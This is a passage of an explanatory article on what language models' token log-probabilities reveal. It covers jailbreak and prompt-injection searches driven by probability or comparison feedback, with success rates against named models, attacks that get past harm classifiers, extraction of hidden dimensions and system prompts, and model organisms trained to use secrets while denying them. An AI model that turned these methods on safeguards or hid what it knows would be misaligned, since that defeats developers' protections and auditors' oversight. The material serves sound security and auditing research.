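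To check for false positives, they ran the same measurement on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of these books, every other passage had a probability below one in 10¹⁵. A long, distinctive passage is therefore very unlikely to reach 0.1% by chance.

### Evidence about one document

A high probability for a passage doesn't show which copy the model learned from. Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An author who wants to show that a developer used their book needs passages that don't appear elsewhere, and even those could have come from a pirated copy or a long review.

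A low probability is even less informative about whether a text was in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *Sandman Slim* but could reproduce almost none of it. The result also depends on prompt length, since Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Membership scores can detect fainter traces, but they need a fair comparison, which is hard to find for a single published book. An author can create one in advance for a new book by writing 100 versions of a sentence and publishing one at random. The author keeps the other 99 private, so they can't be in the training data. If a model later gives the published version the highest probability of the 100, the p-value is 0.01. One sentence may leave too faint a trace to detect, but the author can repeat this with sentences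 throughout the book and combine the results.

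## Attack experiments: inputs optimised with probability feedback

The token probabilities that help an author look for traces of a book can also help an attacker. A common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker who sees only a refusal learns just that the attempt failed, but one who also sees probabilities can tell whether it came closer than the last attempt.

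In experiments, probability feedback has usually made it much easier to fool models with altered images. It has made less difference to text attacks, partly because an attacker without it can ask the model which of two attempts is more likely to work.

### Improving an input step by step

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most adaptive attacks share. In an automated version, a program changes the input, sends it to the model, scores the result and keeps the changes that raise the score. It repeats this until the attack works or the budget runs out.

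Suppose the reply an attacker wants has a probability of 0.001, and a small change to the prompt doubles it to 0.002. Almost every reply to either prompt is still a refusal. An attacker who sees only the text of the replies would need about 12,000 per prompt for the difference to reach two standard errors. With log-probabilities, one request per prompt is enough to show the increase from −6.91 to −6.21.

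A log-probability can also give an attacker much more information than whether the model refused. When 999 in 1,000 replies are refusals, learning whether a reply is a refusal gives 0.011 bits on average. A log-probability between −10 and 0, reported to three decimals, can take 10,000 values and so gives up to 13 bits.

The score is often the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request. An attacker can often get this probability from a list of the most likely first tokens, so this kind of attack may not need forced scoring or the full distribution.

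### Images: fewer probabilities, more queries

Casper and colleagues claim that many black-box and grey-box attacks are "simply indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones". Some attackers use transfer attacks, which they build on an open model and then try on a closed one. Others use many queries to estimate the gradient, which white-box access would give them directly.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested how much the second approach depends on probabilities. They attacked a single image classifier, making small changes to each picture until the classifier gave it a particular wrong label. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of that label for image *x*, they estimated the gradient as:

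$$\nabla P(x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\bigl[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]$$

Each *u*ᵢ is a random pattern of pixel changes, and *σ* sets its strength. The attacker adds the pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and checks which copy makes the wrong label more probable. Averaging the results over *n* patterns shows which way to change the image and takes 2*n* queries.

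This fails if the classifier returns only its top label, because a tiny change rarely alters the label, so nearly every difference is zero. For that case, Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture that already had the wrong label and gradually made it look like the original. In place of the probability, they measured how often the picture kept that label when they added random noise.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
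|---|---|---|
| Probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

(The last row covers 100 images and the others 1,000.)

Hiding the probabilities made the attack over 200 times as expensive but didn't prevent it. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price the paper quotes for one commercial image checker, the median attack would cost about $28 if the attacker saw every probability and $6,500 if they saw only labels. These results support Casper and colleagues' claim for image classifiers, because the attacker uses thousands of queries to approximate what a white-box user can compute directly.

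### Text: gradients are less useful

An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a word entirely, so a gradient gives only a rough idea of which replacements might help. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend searching over text directly.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares one white-box jailbreak method with two that need only text. The white-box method uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on 128 candidates to find the best. One text-only method has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the other picks at random from eight known ways of disguising a request. The table shows the average computation each method had used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time it had succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests.

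| Target model | Gradients | Rewriting by a second model | Known disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The white-box attack used the most computation on every model. According to the paper, about 98% of the computation in its search goes to testing candidates rather than calculating gradients. A user with forced scoring could therefore do most of the same work, using probabilities to test candidates, but without gradients to shortlist them.

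The comparison has limits. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed at most ten steps, while Nasr and colleagues describe the same gradient method as taking 500. The computation counted for the known disguises also leaves out the human effort of inventing them. Computation matters most to an attacker who has the model's weights, whereas one using an API may care more about the number of queries. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for such experiments, therefore records queries, time and computation separately.

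Still, Casper and colleagues' claim is much weaker for text than for images, and they acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They argue that white-box attacks remain useful because they find different failures, such as those triggered by seemingly nonsensical strings that a person is unlikely to try. An auditor who wants to find as many failures as possible would use both kinds of attack.

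### Asking the model to compare two attempts

None of these text experiments isolates the effect of log-probabilities. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) test this effect more directly by replacing the log-probabilities in a search with the model's written judgements.

When asked for a percentage, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model that reads images, kept giving the same few values, mostly 0, 5 or 95, even as the image gradually changed. Asking it which of two images was closer to the goal worked much better. Zhang and colleagues checked its answers against its logits and found that it preferred the worse image only when the two were close. More often, it failed to recognise an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

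The main experiment used 57 photographs that every model identified correctly. An attack succeeded if the model no longer recognised what was in the photograph. Each search could make up to 1,000 queries and change each pixel only by a limited amount. Some searches started from the original photograph, and others from the output of a transfer attack built on three open image models. The table gives success rates for the models whose log-probabilities were available.

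| Model | Text only | Log-probabilities | Transfer alone | Transfer, then text | Transfer, then log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5% | 93% | 67% | 67% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21% | 97% | 68% | 72% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47% | 83% | 76% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26% | 46% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28% | 11% | 63% | 70% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 88% | 93% | 95% | 98% |
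| Average | 30% | 69% | 71% | 75% | 92% |

When the search started from the original photograph, log-probabilities more than doubled the average success rate. Both searches use the feedback only to decide whether to keep a change, so log-probabilities help here by making that decision more accurate. With a fixed number of queries, a search that misses many small improvements can run out before it succeeds.

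Llama 3.2 90B is an exception, as the search with log-probabilities succeeded on 6 photographs and the text-only search on 16. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that log-probabilities helped on every model, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

They also conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way. The three Qwen models fit that pattern, but with log-probabilities the largest was the hardest of the three to fool. The smallest always chose the first image, even after the researchers swapped them, so its answers contained no useful information. The larger models may therefore be better at comparing images rather than easier to deceive. The pattern doesn't hold for closed models. The text-only search succeeded less often on GPT-5 mini (35%) than on GPT-4o mini, and less often on Claude Opus 4 (26%) than on Claude Haiku 3.5 (46%).

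### Text attacks with and without log-probabilities

Zhang and colleagues ran similar comparisons on 56 prompt injections hidden in documents and on jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests. The search changed a short piece of text added to the attack.

| Attack and model | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 61% | 75% |
| Injection, GPT-4o mini | 32% | 86% | 88% |
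| Injection, GPT-4o | 23% | 77% | 75% |
| Jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |

Here the text-only search did at least as well as the log-probability search, except on a single injection on GPT-4o. Text attacks may need fewer small improvements than image attacks, which would make precise feedback less valuable. The text-only jailbreaks averaged between 5 and 32 queries on these four models. Zhang and colleagues don't give matching query counts for the log-probability search, so their results don't show which search is faster.

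The type of feedback probably doesn't fully explain the large difference on GPT-4.1 mini. The search with log-probabilities pushed the model towards agreeing to the request, while the text-only search asked it to compare two prompts. The authors suspect that pushing for agreement triggered the model's defences. The jailbreaks also started from text that earlier researchers had written for particular models. Some of their success came from that text, since the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was already 54% before any search.

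### What hiding log-probabilities achieves

The image results suggest that hiding log-probabilities gives some protection, but less than the first two columns alone imply. An attacker who started with a transfer attack still succeeded 75% of the time without log-probabilities, compared with 92% with them. On Claude Opus 4, for which the researchers couldn't get log-probabilities, text-only feedback raised the success rate of transfer attacks from 32% to 65%. For text attacks, these experiments show little or no benefit from hiding log-probabilities, though a company might still want to hide them to protect details of its model.

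Training a model to refuse to compare jailbreak prompts could block the text-only attack. GPT-4o mini refused to make these comparisons, which left the search without feedback. Zhang and colleagues also suggest looking for long runs of similar queries, though they warn that such defences could hinder legitimate users.

Attacks succeed less often against models with newer safeguards. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used log-probabilities to jailbreak several leading models. Zhang and colleagues used that method for the log-probability jailbreaks above. It still worked every time on three older models, but only 56% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini. The text-only search succeeded on every request to Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaging 12.5 queries, but on only 40% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, averaging 79.

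Companies have also added separate classifiers that look for harmful requests and replies. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an attack that gets past such classifiers using only whether they flagged each attempt. However, the attack set off so many flags that a company monitoring queries in batches might catch it. Some recent tests, including *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), assume that attackers see only text.

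Some services can't hide their probabilities because customers are paying for them. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each possible answer to a developer's question, such as whether an email is about a certain subject, rather than writing text. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, first tried common prompt injections, none of which changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests. They then used Jev's probabilities to search for short additions to a document, avoiding words that named the subject so that the correct answer stayed the same. This reversed 58 of 180 confident answers, and a search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes.

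Additions developed on ten documents from each dataset also reversed 43% of answers on documents the search had never used, while a neutral note reversed none. Attackers who have found such an addition can reuse it without seeing any probabilities. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same search with only the final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probabilities helped. It does show that resistance to a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues found the same with 12 published defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most were originally reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero.

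### Reading safety failures from logits

Defenders can use the same kind of information to see how a jailbreak unfolds. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, made one list of tokens associated with refusing and another of tokens associated with complying. At each step *t* of a reply, they average the ten highest logits from each list and subtract:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

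A negative score means the refusal tokens have the higher average. The full list of log-probabilities would give the same score, since log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant.

Park and colleagues tested this on 720 replies from four open models under three kinds of attack. The score usually turned negative early in failed jailbreaks, and later or not at all in successful ones. The timing of this change predicted success with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for a check based on refusal keywords. But when they calculated the AUROC separately for each combination of model and attack, timing averaged 0.68 and the keyword check 0.70. Timing's small overall lead therefore seems to come from differences between those combinations rather than from better predictions within them.

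They also tried a rule that stops a reply if the score hasn't turned negative within the first five tokens. It cut the overall success rate of attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended heavily on the attack. Averaged over the four models, success fell from 58% to 3% for attacks that wrap a request in a fictional scenario, but stayed at 17% for attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

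The rule wrongly stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the same format as an attack. A modified version reduced this to 12.6% but raised the overall attack success rate to 22.5%. Park and colleagues report no false alarms on ordinary harmless requests. This is surprising, because an ordinary helpful answer probably wouldn't lean towards refusal in its first five tokens either.

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the score moved in the expected direction relative to a refusal signal in the model's hidden states. Even so, Park and colleagues stress that their method shows when a failure develops but does not identify the internal mechanism that causes it.

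This diagnostic needs far more information than an attacker needs to track one opening token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists contain about 100 tokens, most of them improbable at any given step. When Park and colleagues kept only the top 20 tokens, just 2–3% of the refusal tokens remained, and the scores had almost no correlation with the originals. Even the top 200 weren't enough for one of the three attacks. A company could run the diagnostic on its own model, but an outside auditor couldn't run it with the 20 log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returns.

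## Tests of served models: inferring size, hidden prompts and silent changes

Twenty log-probabilities per token are too few for that diagnostic, but outsiders have learned a good deal about commercial models from even less. Companies rarely disclose how large a model is, what instructions they add to each request, or when they change either, so researchers have tried to infer all of these from the outputs. Customers also want to know whether a service is running the model they paid for.

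### The extraction attacks of 2024

In early 2024, two research groups independently measured the hidden dimension of OpenAI models. Both used logit bias to collect long lists of logits and then counted the independent directions in them, as described earlier. The table gives the results and costs reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the final matrix |
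|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiments, confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. The researchers extracted the final matrix only for ada and babbage, at a total cost of less than $20, and then deleted the data.

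The other group, Finlayson and colleagues, did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. But they concluded that the hidden dimension was probably 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two. About 500 corrupted outputs could explain why the drop came later than that.

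That inference is weak. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. Many models use a multiple of 128, and 4,608 (36 × 128) falls within the measured range without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. The measurement therefore supports "about 4,600 or somewhat less" better than 4,096.

Neither attack reached below the last layer. In the open model LLaMA 65B, that layer holds about 0.4% of the weights. The attacks did not reveal the number of layers, the total number of weights or the training data.

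Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion weights per token, since most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. They warned that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For example, the open models Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but the second has about 18 times as many weights.

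Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs after learning of the attack. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should consider leaving the access in place, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor build a better model and the same outputs let customers check what a company is serving.

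### NightVision: one log-probability at a time

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues studied what an outsider could still learn without logit bias or a list of alternative tokens. Their attack, NightVision, uses only the log-probability of each sampled token and the service's response time.

Counting directions requires the same tokens for every prompt, which are hard to collect by random sampling. Suppose repeated sampling turns up "mat", "chair" and "train" after one prompt, and "mat", "train" and "pear" after another. Only "mat" and "train" can go into the table. The attacker needs at least *d* shared tokens and *d* prompts to find a hidden dimension of *d*.

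NightVision therefore looks for prompts that make the model spread its probability over very many possible next tokens. Strings of five random characters from sources such as Chinese, Arabic, Braille and emoji work well. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and only 14% at temperature 2. For a prompt with a more predictable continuation, the top 100 still had 34% at temperature 2.

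Even with ideal prompts, the attack needs a huge number of samples. If all *V* tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, the expected number that turn up under every one of *D* prompts after *N* samples each would be about:

$$V\left(1 - e^{-N/V}\right)^D$$

If all tokens were equally likely, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, it would take about 870,000 samples per prompt to get 4,096 tokens that appear for every prompt. Real distributions are uneven, so they require more samples. NightVision reduces the number needed by discarding the prompts and tokens with the most missing entries until the remaining table is complete.

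The next step is to find where the signal in this table ends and the rounding errors begin. The 2024 attacks had nearly complete logits, which produced a sharp drop at that point. NightVision's table usually gives a smooth slope instead, so the program finds the sharpest bend within a limited range and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open models that they ran themselves. The average error was 23% overall and 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12.

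Of the 32 models, 11 have a hidden dimension of 2,048, so always guessing 2,048 would be exactly right more often than NightVision is. But that guess would be off by about 41% on average, so NightVision does extract information, mainly by distinguishing small models from larger ones.

The largest errors, between 49% and 64%, came from models whose tables were probably still too small. Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, but even at the maximum budget the program searched for a bend only between 1,655 and 3,077. None of the models had a hidden dimension above 4,096, so the attack's accuracy on wider models is unknown.

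### Estimating depth from response times

Timing provides information about the number of layers. NightVision sends long prompts and asks for a single token in reply, so that the service spends most of its time reading the prompt. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with *L* layers, the time should be roughly:

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

The attacker times open models of known size to find *β* and *α*, then times the target and solves for *L*. A standard formula then gives the number of weights, which is about 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*² for a Llama-style model with typical proportions. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula gives 8.0 billion, almost exactly the true count.

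Timing reveals only the product of the number of layers, *L*, and the hidden dimension, *d*, so an error in *d* also makes the estimate of *L* wrong. If the attacker wrongly estimated Llama 3.1 8B's hidden dimension as 2,048, the same response times would imply 64 layers and 4.0 billion weights.

For models with at least 3 billion weights, the average error was about 50% for both depth and total size, even when the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension. With NightVision's own estimate of the hidden dimension, they report average errors of about 25% for depth and 65% for size. The depth error is oddly lower with the estimated dimension, but the two averages probably cover different sets of models. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%.

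Timing would be harder to use on a commercial service. The researchers had each machine to themselves and sent one request at a time, whereas a customer's request may wait in a queue or share a processor with others. The formula also assumes a particular design, and Qwen3.5 models didn't fit the same line as the others because some of their layers take time proportional to ℓ rather than ℓ². An outsider wouldn't know which line to use for a closed model.

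### What the attack would cost

NightVision typically needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, with a median of about $400,000. At 10 cents per million, it would cost a tenth as much. The 2024 attack found the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for $800.

The number of requests is another obstacle. At the maximum budget of a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts, the attack needs 20 billion requests, which would take nearly eight months at 1,000 per second. Nearly all the tokens are input, because each request contains about 40 tokens and returns one. The attack would be much cheaper on a service that let users draw many samples from a prompt and charged for the prompt only once.

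Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision costs between 12 and 190 times as much as the logit-bias attack. This comparison favours NightVision in two ways. It includes only the cases in which NightVision came within 30% of the right answer, while the logit-bias attack is usually almost exact. It also assumes that the logit-bias attack measures every token in the vocabulary, although slightly more than *d* tokens are enough to find the hidden dimension *d*. For OLMo-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, measuring only that many tokens would in principle raise the ratio from 33 to about 800.

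The researchers didn't run NightVision on any closed service. NightVision shows that a single log-probability per token still reveals something about a model's architecture, but a competitor would have to pay a great deal for a rough answer. It may be easier to get one from text alone. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Bojie Li, calibrated on open models of known size, that estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows.

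### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many companies put a hidden prompt in front of each user's message, for example to give a chatbot a name or forbid certain topics. The prompt affects the probability of every possible next token, including the ones the model doesn't choose. If the prompt limits the model to cooking, "oven" and "recipe" may become more probable as the first word even when the reply starts with "Hello".

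In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the full next-token distribution that the prompt produced. The inverter saw only the distribution for the first token of the reply, because full distributions for every token would have been hard to collect and too large to process.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) made the lists much shorter in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. As explained earlier, about *d* log-probabilities contain all the information in the full list. The toy model gives "chair", "train" and "pear" log-probabilities of −1.362, −3.362 and −4.362 after "The cat sat on the". Subtracting the value for "pear" from the other two gives the hidden state, (3, 1). In a real model, the same subtraction gives the hidden state multiplied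 by an unknown matrix, and the inverter can learn to use it in that form.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the list from 100,277 values to about 4,600. An attacker can therefore collect 21 steps of a reply for less than the price of one full distribution. The extra steps help because models often repeat parts of their prompts. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear".

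The table shows how often each method recovered the whole prompt word for word from Llama 2 Chat. The figures for Morris and colleagues come from a version of their method tuned for that model. The text-only method, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), trains an inverter on the model's written replies.

| Method | What the inverter sees | Prompts like those in training | Coding requests | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts |
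|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One full distribution | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | Text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | One short list | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues | 64 short lists | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With a single step, the short lists worked about as well as the original, untuned version of the 2023 method, so the improvement came mostly from the additional steps. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of the coding requests when given 16 steps and 57% when given 32.

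The danger to companies' hidden prompts is probably smaller than these results suggest. The test prompts were ordinary requests, and Nazir and colleagues found that system prompts were much harder to recover. Their inverter's token F1, which measures word overlap, was only 38 and 34 out of 100 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 87 to 89 on prompts like those in training when the inverter saw at least 32 steps. Later training may teach models not to reveal system prompts. Results on ordinary prompts were also lower for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model, with at most 33% exact recovery on prompts like those in training.

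An attacker doesn't always need probabilities. Llama 2 without chat training often repeats its prompt when asked. The best of several such requests recovered 65% of Anthropic's prompts exactly, compared with 35% for the inverter. The same requests never recovered a whole prompt from the chat version.

The inverter must also first be trained on the target model's outputs. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on 2 million prompts. With 16 steps per prompt and 4,600 values per step, the same training set for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would contain about 150 billion log-probabilities. Training on an open model and then attacking a different one avoids collecting this data from the target, but it works poorly. Their inverter trained on Llama 2 had a token F1 of 38 on Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 61 for the text-only method.

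The method also relies on logit bias to get values for the same tokens at each step, and Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing logit bias would block the method.

### Is the service running the right model?

Customers can use some of the same information to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Several services may offer the same open model, and each can save money by quietly running a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

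Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well customers could detect a silently substituted model, assuming they had access to a genuine copy for comparison. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well, since its answer may identify the model family but not whether someone has quantised it. A company can also change the answer with a hidden prompt.

Classifiers trained on the models' writing did no better. In earlier work, they had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. When telling quantised models from the originals, they scored between 48% and 52% in every test, which is what guessing would achieve.

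Standard benchmarks can also miss the substitution of one model for another. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and a version with 8-bit weights scored 77.8%. A dishonest company could recognise the benchmark's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A more sensitive approach is to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in 2024, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Let *x* and *x′* be two answers from the genuine model, *y* and *y′* two answers from the service, and *k* the number of positions where two answers have the same token:

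$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sources match at 10. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If both sources were the same model, the result would be close to zero.

Chance alone can produce a positive value, so the test pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the value, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as high as the original, the customer concludes that the models differ.

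Cai and colleagues applied this test to answers of up to 50 tokens from 25 prompts. For models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. It did better on two 70-billion-weight models, but only if the service used the quantised version for most requests. When the service used it for 20% of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

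Mixing is so effective because MMD² shrinks to *s*² times its full value when only a share *s* of the answers comes from the substitute. With *s* = 0.2, the 4 in the example becomes 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from chance differences.

### Log-probabilities and serving noise

Log-probabilities let the customer compare models more directly, by running the same text through the genuine model and checking whether its log-probabilities match those from the service. A small change to the weights alters nearly all the log-probabilities, even if the generated text stays the same.

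In practice, the probabilities don't match exactly even when the weights are identical. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits would work out (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it started with 0.4 + 0.4, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101. Different processors and programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on which other customers' requests the machine is handling.

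Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B with two versions each of two popular programs, on two types of Nvidia processor. The log-probabilities varied between these set-ups, sometimes from the first few tokens.

Such differences have a greater effect on text. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ. Cai and colleagues asked several services to always choose the most likely token and compared the answers with those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across 100 questions, the services' answers never matched exactly, so a customer who treated any mismatch as fraud would accuse every service.

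In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could give different log-probabilities for the same request, apparently because several slightly different copies of the model were running. They identified which copy had answered from the gap between the two highest log-probabilities. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo with four such copies, they estimated that this variation would raise an attacker's cost of extracting the model's output space from $512 to $2,724.

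Cai and colleagues call log-probabilities the strongest software test but "not sufficiently accurate". They also claim that log-probabilities can reliably reveal quantisation. But their experiment measured how much log-probabilities vary when the same model runs on different processors or programs, not how often the test would catch a quantised model. To support the claim, they would need to show that quantisation changes log-probabilities by more than this variation.

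The comparison also requires a genuine copy of the model, so customers can't use it on closed models. Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 companies in March 2025, and four of them returned no log-probabilities.

They see more promise in hardware that can certify which program and weights it is running. In their test with Llama 3 8B, this reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous ones. Companies would have to agree to use such hardware, and customers would have to trust its manufacturer.

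### Tracking a model over time

A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare the service's current outputs with its past ones, and doesn't need a genuine copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, addresses the use of log-probabilities for this comparison.

A basic test can be very cheap. The customer regularly sends the same short prompt, asks for one token, and records the log-probability of a particular token in the returned list. Averaging many requests reduces the noise. If individual values have a standard deviation of *σ* and the customer sends *n* requests before and *n* after a suspected change, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of:

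$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose the service divides requests equally between two types of processor, which give a token log-probabilities of −0.70 and −0.74. The average is −0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.02. With 50 requests in each of two periods, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.004, so the customer could detect a shift of 0.012 at three standard errors. If each request takes ten tokens in total, the test uses 1,000 tokens and costs a tenth of a cent at $1 per million tokens.

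To detect the same change from text alone, the customer would need more than 120,000 samples from each period.

With log-probabilities, the customer would need four times as many requests to detect a shift half as large. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A customer who tests one prompt every day should expect about one false alarm a year, even with a threshold of three standard errors.

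A change in how requests are routed can also cause a real shift. If the service in the example started sending 80% of requests to the first type of processor, the average would rise from −0.72 to −0.708, the same shift of 0.012, although the model hasn't changed. Looking at the individual values would help in this case, because they would still all be −0.70 or −0.74, whereas a retrained model would probably produce new ones. With dozens of machine types and constantly changing traffic, the two explanations would be harder to separate.

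The test can't distinguish new weights from a new hidden prompt, because both change the log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues describe a way to tell them apart using longer lists of values. In the earlier toy model, whether P(mat) × P(pear) = P(chair) × P(train) holds depends only on the last layer. A new hidden prompt would change all four probabilities but preserve the equation, while retraining the last layer would usually break it.

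Real models have many such relationships, which together act as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia 70M, a model whose developers published copies from different stages of training. An output from one copy matched that copy's signature but not the signatures of the copies saved just before and after it. If a model's outputs change while its signature stays the same, the likely causes are a new hidden prompt or retraining that did not change the last layer.

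The signature could also expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own, even if the company adds a hidden prompt. A match would be strong evidence, but the lack of one would prove little, since the company could have changed the signature by fine-tuning the model slightly. Customers would also need thousands of log-probabilities for each output, which in 2024 meant using logit bias. The restrictions that companies introduced to protect their architecture therefore make this check harder.

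## Experiments with planted secrets: hidden capabilities and internal causes

Log-probabilities can show that a company has changed a model, but an auditor may also want to know whether a model can do something dangerous that it never does in tests. With an ordinary model, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the method failed. Researchers therefore train models, called model organisms, with a known secret or flaw and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often each method misses it. If they include harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

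### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models with three kinds of secret:

- The word models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never write it.
- The instruction model obeys orders hidden in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, but never reveals what they mean.
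- The gender models answer personal questions as if they knew that the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man), but deny knowing.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets, since a secret that a model never learned would otherwise count as a missed detection. All three kinds of model acted on their secrets about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt.

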